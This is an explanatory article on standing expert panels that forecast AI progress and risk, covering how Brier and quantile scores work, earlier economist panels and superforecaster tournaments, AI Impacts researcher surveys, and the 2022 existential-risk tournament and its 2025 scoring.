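# Standing expert panels that forecast AI and are scored over time

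## What a forecasting panel is and how forecasts are scored

A standing forecasting panel is a group of people who repeatedly forecast the same subject under rules the organisers fix in advance, so that anyone can check the forecasts as events happen. The main example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people forecast, started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years.

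Such a panel is meant to help with a disagreement that argument alone has not settled. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-run risks to humanity. Its 169 participants included both subject specialists and people with proven forecasting records, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The forecasters thought a catastrophe this century was much less likely than the specialists did. A government deciding which group to believe cannot wait until 2100 to see who was right.

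The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines "catastrophe" in these questions as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population, that is over 800 million deaths. The institute asks separately about catastrophe from any cause and catastrophe that AI directly causes.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, suggest a way to assess long-run forecasts before their outcomes are known. They would score people on questions that resolve soon, then look at what the most accurate of them expect in the long run. They treat the link between short-run and long-run accuracy as something to investigate, and it may turn out to be weak. Studying it requires keeping the same people on the panel and scoring them sensibly.

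### Asking the same people again

Most surveys of AI experts happen once, so they record only what a group thought at one time. An organiser can repeat the survey a year later with a new sample, but the comparison is hard to interpret. If the typical estimate of some risk rises from 5% to 10%, people may have changed their minds, or the second survey may have reached a more worried group. The typical estimate can also stay at 5% while half the experts double their estimates and the rest halve theirs.

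A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so it can measure how each person's answers change. Murphy and colleagues call LEAP the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The closest precedent they found was research that matched some respondents to answers they had given years before.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel members a question from the first round again. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over about nine months. Because FRI went back to the same panel instead of drawing a new sample, the rise is much less likely to come from a change in who answered. It could still do so in part, because panels lose members over time, which is called attrition. If sceptics drop out first, the group's figure rises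 even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing only the people who answered both times avoids this problem.

A panel also builds a record for each member. The organiser of a one-off survey who keeps names can score the answers, but only a panel organiser can go back to the people who did well and ask them something new. Panel members see how their past forecasts fared and how others answered, and Murphy and colleagues expect them to adjust. The drawback is that after a few years they may no longer forecast like experts who never joined.

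### The people and the questions

Each round of a panel survey, with its own set of questions, is a wave. LEAP runs one roughly every month.

Domain experts are people the organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject. LEAP's experts are computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. FRI looked for signs of professional standing, such as citations and employers, and did not require skill at forecasting.

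Superforecasters qualified on their forecasting record alone. Murphy and colleagues define them as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in any year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both concentrate on geopolitics, so the label reflects past accuracy mostly on subjects such as elections and wars. It doesn't show whether that skill lasts or carries over to AI.

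Reports on these panels often refer to "the median expert", meaning the middle answer when all the experts' answers to a question are put in order. A different person may give the middle answer to each question. The median also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. When LEAP asked its experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median answer was 18%, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more.

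Finally, every question needs resolution criteria, which are rules written before anyone forecasts that set out how the organisers will determine the answer. Without them, two people who disagree can each claim afterwards to have been right. Even careful wording can fail. FRI dropped a LEAP question about AI in school lessons from its analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways, so their forecasts could not be compared.

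### Scoring a yes/no forecast

The usual score for a yes/no question is the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number $f$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome $o$ as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

and lower is better. Suppose the event happens. A forecaster who said 70% scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$. One who said 40% scores $(0.4 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, four times as bad. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.49 and 0.16. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for knowing nothing.

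Average scores over many questions are harder to interpret. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds report in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that superforecasters average 0.086 on ForecastBench, FRI's benchmark for comparing AI systems with people at forecasting. A person who gave a 71% chance to every event that happened and a 29% chance to every event that did not would score about the same.

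Because errors are squared, scores barely distinguish between low probabilities when the event does not occur. If two forecasters give a disaster a 1% and a 10% chance and it does not occur, they score 0.0001 and 0.01, a gap of about 0.01. Two forecasters who gave 50% and 60% to an event that did occur would score 0.09 apart, a gap nine times as large, although they disagreed much less. So even if no catastrophe had occurred by 2100, we would learn very little about whether 1% or 10% had been the better estimate. This is a further reason to test forecasters on other questions.

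### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to solve a problem at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters who faced a bad scoring system learned to play the system, and he wanted one that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". The squared error does this. If a forecaster believes the chance is $p$ and announces $q$, the score that she should expect is

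$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Nothing she announces can alter the first term on the right, and the second is smallest, at zero, when $q = p$.

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and a worse one, 0.30, if they report 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

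A scoring rule can easily lose this property. If forecasters are scored by plain distance instead of squared distance, one who believes 70% and announces $q$ expects a penalty of $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest when she announces 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake when Kučinskas and colleagues proposed a friendlier "Brier Index", which takes the square root of the Brier score and converts it to a percentage. They wrote that the index was still strictly proper because it left the ranking of forecasters unchanged. A reader pointed out that the square root of the Brier score on a single question is the plain distance. The institute accepted the correction and published an addendum explaining why the benchmark's ranking was unaffected.

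The mathematics also holds only if forecasters care about their expected score. If only the top few win a prize, a forecaster may do better by giving bolder numbers than she believes. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in LEAP's scoring.

### Scoring a numerical forecast

Many questions about AI ask for a quantity, such as a percentage or a sum of money. For these the organisers ask for quantile forecasts. The 25th percentile forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks has a 25% chance of lying above the outcome, the 50th is an even bet, and the 75th has a 75% chance of lying above it. Each receives its own quantile score, also called pinball loss. For a forecast $r$ at level $\alpha$ and an outcome $x$, the loss is

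$$\alpha\,(x - r) \text{ if } x \ge r, \qquad (1-\alpha)\,(r - x) \text{ if } x < r.$$

On the work-hours question, the median answers from LEAP's experts were 9%, 18% and 28% for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Suppose one forecaster gave exactly those numbers and the true figure for 2030 turns out to be 30%. Her 25th percentile forecast is 21 points too low, which adds a penalty of $0.25 \times 21 = 5.25$. Her 50th is 12 points too low, which adds $0.5 \times 12 = 6$, and her 75th is 2 points too low, which adds $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$. Her total score is 12.75, and again lower is better.

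The unequal weights make the score proper. If a forecaster raises her 75th percentile forecast by one point, her penalty falls by 0.75 when the outcome lies above the forecast and rises by 0.25 when it lies below. These changes balance on average when she thinks the outcome has exactly a one in four chance of lying above her forecast, which is the definition of a 75th percentile.

Now give a second forecaster the same middle value but much more confidence: 16%, 18% and 20%.

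| True figure | Forecasts of 9, 18 and 28 | Forecasts of 16, 18 and 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 4.75 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 12.75 | 17.00 |

The confident forecaster scores far better if the middle value is right and clearly worse if the outcome falls well outside her range. The total penalty for the two outer forecasts is always a quarter of the distance between them, plus the size of the miss if the outcome falls outside that range. Epidemiologists score disease forecasts in much the same way. The weighted interval score in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) adds up range widths and penalties for misses, and is equivalent to a weighted sum of quantile scores.

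### Calibration is only half of it

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Good forecasting takes more than calibration, as Brier's own example shows.

Brier took ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but wouldn't have helped anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would score 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better and scores are double those on the modern scale. The actual forecaster, who gave high probabilities to some occasions and low ones to others, scored 0.19. He had discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

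A forecaster can also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones without being well calibrated. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones. But rain fell on only about half of the occasions to which he had given 80% or more, so he needed to adjust his probability scale. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of probabilistic forecasting as making forecasts as concentrated as possible while keeping them calibrated.

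This matters for panels because forecasters can fake calibration more easily than the ability to tell events apart, simply by being cautious. Someone who answers every question about AI with the historical rate may look well calibrated without knowing which developments are coming.

### How many questions it takes

On a single question, an overconfident forecaster can be more likely than not to outscore a better one. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.09. If it doesn't, she gets the worse score, 0.81 against 0.49. Her average settles at 0.25, against 0.21 for the better forecaster, only over many such questions.

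A hundred questions are often too few to identify the better forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 yes/no questions, setting each forecaster's typical error in estimating the true probabilities. When one forecaster's typical error was 10 percentage points and the other's was 15, the better one won only about three-quarters of the time. He then entered 300 forecasters in the same contest, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical forecasts and so got nearly identical scores, while some of the many middling forecasters happened to err in the direction of the actual outcomes.

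The effect weakens if even the best forecasters make sizeable errors. Aldous says a more serious flaw in his model is that it assumes forecasters err independently. Real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whoever ranks first after one year is the best forecaster. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) accordingly defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, across many questions. Relative performance is easiest to judge when everyone has answered the same questions. Otherwise, Gneiting and Raftery note, differences in how predictable the questions were get mixed up with differences between forecasters.

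LEAP asks five or six questions a wave, or 60 to 70 a year, and many can't be scored for years. The scores are probably weaker evidence of skill than that number suggests, because the outcomes are correlated. If AI advances faster than most people expected, benchmark results, investment and use at work will probably all be high, and a forecaster who was simply bullish about everything will look skilled on all of them.

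## Earlier panels and surveys, 1968 to 2024

Economists were scoring a forecasting panel with correlated outcomes long before anyone tried it with AI. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. Every quarter the organisers ask a few dozen professional forecasters at banks, consultancies, universities and elsewhere to predict growth, inflation, unemployment and similar figures. Researchers can score more than fifty years of these forecasts against official statistics.

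### The economists' panel

Members answer anonymously, but each has an identification number that lets researchers follow their record. Some leave or skip quarters, and the organisers recruit replacements. This makes it hard to compare members fairly, since one who joined in 2010 never had to forecast the 2008 recession.

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2012), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, adjusted for the difficulty of each quarter by dividing each member's squared error by the average squared error of everyone who forecast that quarter. If the panel's average is 4 and a member's squared error is 2, she scores 0.5, and a score of 1 is average whether the quarter was easy or hard. Some members averaged well below 1. To test whether luck could explain this, the researchers gave every member a forecast drawn at random from those submitted for the same quarter, then recalculated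 the scores. Members of this shuffled panel have no skill, so its best scores are due to luck.

The best real forecasters did hardly better than the luckiest members of the shuffled panels, but a fairly small group of real forecasters did worse than chance could explain. The record was therefore useful for identifying a few people to ignore, but it gave little reason to follow anyone in particular.

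If some members were reliably better, giving them extra weight should beat a simple average. Genre, Kenny, Meyler and Timmermann (2013), in *Combining Expert Forecasts*, tested many weighting methods on a similar panel run by the European Central Bank. Few beat the simple average, and none did so consistently across variables and periods. Turnover is part of the problem, because the quality of a weight depends on the track record used to set it. Capistrán and Timmermann (2009), in *Forecast Combination with Entry and Exit of Experts*, found that members joining and leaving could badly hurt the usual weighting methods, while correcting the simple average for its past bias worked well.

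### The geopolitical tournaments

IARPA's forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015 had much more encouraging results. Research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events, such as a leader leaving office by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. After each year it grouped the top 2%, its superforecasters, into small teams.

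Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the superforecasters stayed well ahead across hundreds of questions in both of the next two years. As a group, they did not slip back towards the average, even though some of them must have got there by luck. However, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) say in *Superforecasting* that about 30% of superforecasters fell out of the top 2% in the following year.

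It isn't clear how much of their lead the superforecasters would have kept if the project hadn't singled them out. Being selected gave them able teammates, a title to live up to and a reason to put in more hours. Mellers and colleagues think the lead came partly from skill the superforecasters already had and partly from how the project treated them.

Skill lasted in the tournament but barely showed up among the economists, probably mostly because the tournament had a wider range of people. Thousands of volunteers differ enormously in ability and effort, so the top 2% are far above the middle. A few dozen professional economists who read the same data releases and use similar models perform similarly, which leaves little room for a lasting gap. The tournament also had many questions about unrelated countries, most of which closed within months, so luck had a chance to even out. The economists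 forecast a few variables that move together, so one unexpected recession makes nearly all of them inaccurate that year.

Effort also made more difference in the tournament, where participants could see their scores and revise a forecast whenever news came in. An anonymous economist who submits one set of numbers a quarter has much less to gain from trying harder.

The two records are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the settings differ in all of these ways at once. A panel of AI experts is more like the economists in the questions it faces, since AI outcomes tend to move together, and perhaps in its members too. If so, its scores will probably show who a few of the bad forecasters are well before they show who any of the good ones are.

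### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys of AI researchers rarely questioned the same people again, and nobody used them to track individual accuracy. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first of these surveys. In 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied.

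Their main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2061. Respondents disagreed a lot, however. Those with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74.

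Four more surveys followed, one by another research group and three by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads.

| Asked in | Replies (response rate) | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524 (20%), of which 296 used | 2060, on an easier definition |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |
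| 2024 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 used | 2042 |

The 2019 survey included a small panel. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, invited 2,652 new researchers and also recontacted all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They believed they were the first to resurvey the same people for forecasts of AI progress. Of the 352, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers.

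The study's two comparisons gave different results. Between everyone surveyed in 2016 and the new respondents in 2019, the 50% year hardly moved, from 2058 to 2060. The 2058 figure comes from the 2016 answers, which Zhang and colleagues combined by a different method. Among the 49 people who answered both times, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift was not statistically significant and may be noise. The new respondents had also seen an easier definition, under which machines need to outdo the typical paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier target should bring the date forward, so an unchanged date is compatible with researchers having become more sceptical. The comparison can't show whether they did, because both the people and the question changed.

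In the same survey, 29% of the 2016 respondents who did not return had taken their first degree in Asia, against 14% of those who did. Respondents with first degrees from Asia had expected high-level machine intelligence soonest. Zhang and colleagues compared the 49 returning respondents only with their own earlier answers, so attrition can't explain the move from 2062 to 2076.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 50% year moved from 2060 to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. AI Impacts had also widened the invitation from two publication venues to six, which might have brought in people with different views. But respondents from the original two venues gave answers very similar to those of the full group, so the shift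 probably reflects a real change of opinion among researchers.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results more than 18 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers invited 19,874 authors, received 2,052 replies and removed those from people invited by mistake. The 50% year had moved earlier again, to 2042.

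Portfolio reports that the researchers think their sample probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that supply the mailing list. If these staff expect faster progress than academics do, 2042 is too late to represent the whole field, and each new survey that draws on the same venues will miss more of them.

The surveys also produced a much-quoted figure on extinction. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that the median was 10% in the 2024 survey. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys, so some of the rise could come from a change in who answered.

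AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good evidence that the 2023 figure wasn't caused by worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This doesn't show that 5% is a good estimate, and AI Impacts itself describes such answers as rough and not highly reliable.

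### What the researcher surveys left open

Small changes in wording moved the answers a lot, which is one reason to doubt them. For each forecast about timing, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers describe the same curve, so the wording shouldn't matter. In 2023, people who named years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 that made headlines.

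Grace and colleagues saw this effect from the start, in 2016. They found no clear guidance in the research on which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. AI Impacts has kept the same mixture every time, so comparisons between years remain informative, but the calendar date itself depends on this arbitrary choice of mixture.

The gap is even larger between two ways of asking about complete automation. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others forecast when machines could do so for every occupation. In 2023 the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though they ought to be close because occupations consist of tasks. The occupation question followed questions about particular jobs and omitted an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Either difference might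 have contributed, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They count such framing effects, along with the very wide spread of answers, as signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters across the survey's range of questions.

The wording of the resolution criteria is a worse problem for anyone who wants to score the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, a task such as folding laundry counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, and respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. That wording suits a survey of what researchers think about the technology, but it means that a public demonstration can only prove a forecast of feasibility right. If no lab has demonstrated laundry folding by 2030, a forecaster can still say that a lab could have done it but chose not to.

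Respondents also had no financial reason to be accurate. AI Impacts paid about $50 for taking part, to persuade busy people to reply, and the payment did not depend on their answers. Paying for accuracy would not have told the organisers much about individuals either. To keep the survey short, they showed each respondent only four of the 39 tasks, chosen at random, so two researchers would often have had no task in common. Even with perfect resolution criteria, four answers each would have been too few to identify the good forecasters, since a hundred shared questions are often not enough.

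These surveys are evidence of what researchers as a group believed at a given time, and the larger ones are fairly good evidence. LEAP's organisers designed their panel with several of the surveys' weaknesses in mind.

### Checking the milestones

Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as translating languages as well as a fluent amateur or writing a bestselling novel. They gave 20 of these at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years. Grace and colleagues pointed out that these nearer-term forecasts would give evidence about the experts' reliability.

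In *Scoring Forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore scored the survey's median forecasts against his own judgment of which milestones AI systems had publicly reached by early 2023. The forecasts implied that nine milestones would be reached by then, and he counted ten. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if the experts had expected everything 1.5 times later (0.26) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

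The group's score of about 0.21 is a respectable result for the overall pace of progress, but it is little evidence that the group could tell the early milestones from the late ones. Ten of the 32 milestones were met, or 31%, and a person who had given every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody in 2016 could have known that rate in advance, so getting it nearly right is an achievement. The score also rests on one person's judgement about vague criteria, and Levermore himself doubted that accuracy on these questions is much evidence of accuracy on the long-range ones.

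The milestone forecasts shifted between surveys, too. In 2019 respondents expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. For the 2016 answers, Zhang and colleagues give 2059 and the original paper gives 2049, presumably because the two teams combined the answers differently. The 2019 respondents also expected several other milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. But when AI Impacts compared its 2022 and 2023 results with those from 2016, 15 of the 18 comparable milestones had moved later. Because the surveys had different respondents and averaging methods, it is impossible to say whether researchers changed their minds twice.

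Specialists had seen the need for checks like Levermore's some years before. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked 15 experts which questions research on AI forecasting should address, then had them rate one another's suggestions. Checking forecasts that have only partly come due was among the highest priorities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that most earlier forecasts of AI did badly partly because they aimed at general machine intelligence, which has no agreed measure. Chess does have one, and in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997.

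Six years later, a review from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), still listed resolved forecasts among the things the field lacked. Language models drafted most of the review's text.

More recent scoring has raised a further problem, which better resolution criteria won't fix. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a different survey, in which people forecast AI developments during 2025 and also said when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Those who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate on the one-year questions, with the later group slightly ahead by a margin that could easily be due to chance. When people agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about the following decades, scoring their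 short-run forecasts doesn't settle the disagreement.

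## The 2022 risk tournament and its scoring in 2025

Epoch AI compared forecasts that covered a single year, while the Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the chance of disasters as late as 2100 and forecast dozens of outcomes that would be known within a few years. In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had come due and checked whether the most accurate participants were more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. It found no statistically significant difference.

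### How the tournament worked

About half of the participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, mostly people who studied AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats at universities, research labs and think tanks.

These experts were not representative of their fields. Reader comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) quoted figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on preventing AI catastrophe, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. That is a guess, but the expert results below do come only from experts who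 were willing to spend months on a forecasting tournament.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked for revised forecasts. Next they merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for forecasts again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants also explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

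Every participant had to answer the questions about the risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost, and could answer more if they liked. Some people answered all 45 but others answered fewer, so two participants might have only some of their questions in common.

No one can yet tell who is right about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and their scores depended on how close those predictions came. The idea is that a forecaster who expects the others to look hard for the right answer will predict them best by doing the same. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method against real outcomes in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Forecasters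 randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group.

That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a question on which no evidence will arrive for decades. On such a question, the method could just as well reward knowing what a particular crowd tends to think. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations, to encourage participants to persuade one another.

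### What each group expected by 2100

The median forecasts were far apart. "Extinction" here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The top two rows cover experts from every field in the tournament, and the bottom two cover only AI experts. There were only 30 AI experts, compared with 88 superforecasters, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. The AI experts thought an AI catastrophe was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction from AI about eight times as likely.

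The experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Both groups put extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had thought experts might be worse at handling small probabilities in general, and this agreement counts against that. However, asteroid strikes have a known historical rate, and an AI catastrophe has none. Without such a rate, participants may have relied on their general outlook. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks.

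Disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive explains only a little of the gap. The median expert expected it in 2046 and the median superforecaster in 2060. After the tournament the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or something equally transformative, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts were still six times as worried, compared with about nine times before. (The follow-up question left out the tournament's detailed definition of extinction, so the comparison is rough.)

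I would not lean on the exact size of the smallest figures, and neither did the organisers.

Karger said that researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. According to a reader of the report, when the institute surveyed the public separately, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities were probably less susceptible to it. That is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a test result. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates is more reliable than either group's estimate, because both groups answered the same questions in the same format.

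Less worried forecasters seemed to get higher reciprocal scores. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score gave a median 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored well because they knew each other.

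### Four months of argument

*The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would converge on good predictions. The groups did not converge, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others.

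In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that if participants had been weighing evidence impartially, four months of sharing their best arguments should have changed some minds. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long range.

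Two participants gave more mundane explanations in comments under the institute's announcement. One recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. The other doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive "adversarial collaboration", in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks reading, discussing online and meeting by video call. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Because the groups remained far apart, the clumsy format of the 2022 tournament was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

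### The scores in 2025

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The total presumably counts each date in a question separately. The 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* sets out the main results.

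The institute reported nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own field. The most accurate group in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.18 separates the middle person in a hundred from someone about seven places higher.

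A comparison group of educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant, which is roughly the 3rd percentile. So the 38 questions could detect a large difference in ability. Scores from the economists' panel similarly identified weak forecasters much better than strong ones.

Individual participants did no better than assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and these methods are hard to beat on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median beat the no-change method only weakly and did not beat the trend.

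AI was where trends and caution failed. The institute worked out what probability each group had given to the result that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
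| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four results, the superforecasters by more. Treating the results as yes/no events and each group's figures as one person's forecasts gives an average Brier score of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%.

The experts did much better on AI, but the overall scores were level because the superforecasters did better on other questions, including those on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected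 faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The level overall scores therefore don't show that either group could predict what would happen.

### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The institute then tested whether participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was related to their long-run risk estimates. It sorted participants by accuracy into four equal groups (quartiles) and took each quartile's median estimate of each risk by 2100. It measured the uncertainty in these medians by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new group at random from the people in a quartile, with some picked more than once and others not at all, and recalculating the median. The range that contains 95% of the recalculated medians shows how much the figure depends on who happened to be in the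 quartile. With 169 participants, a quartile has about 42 people at most.

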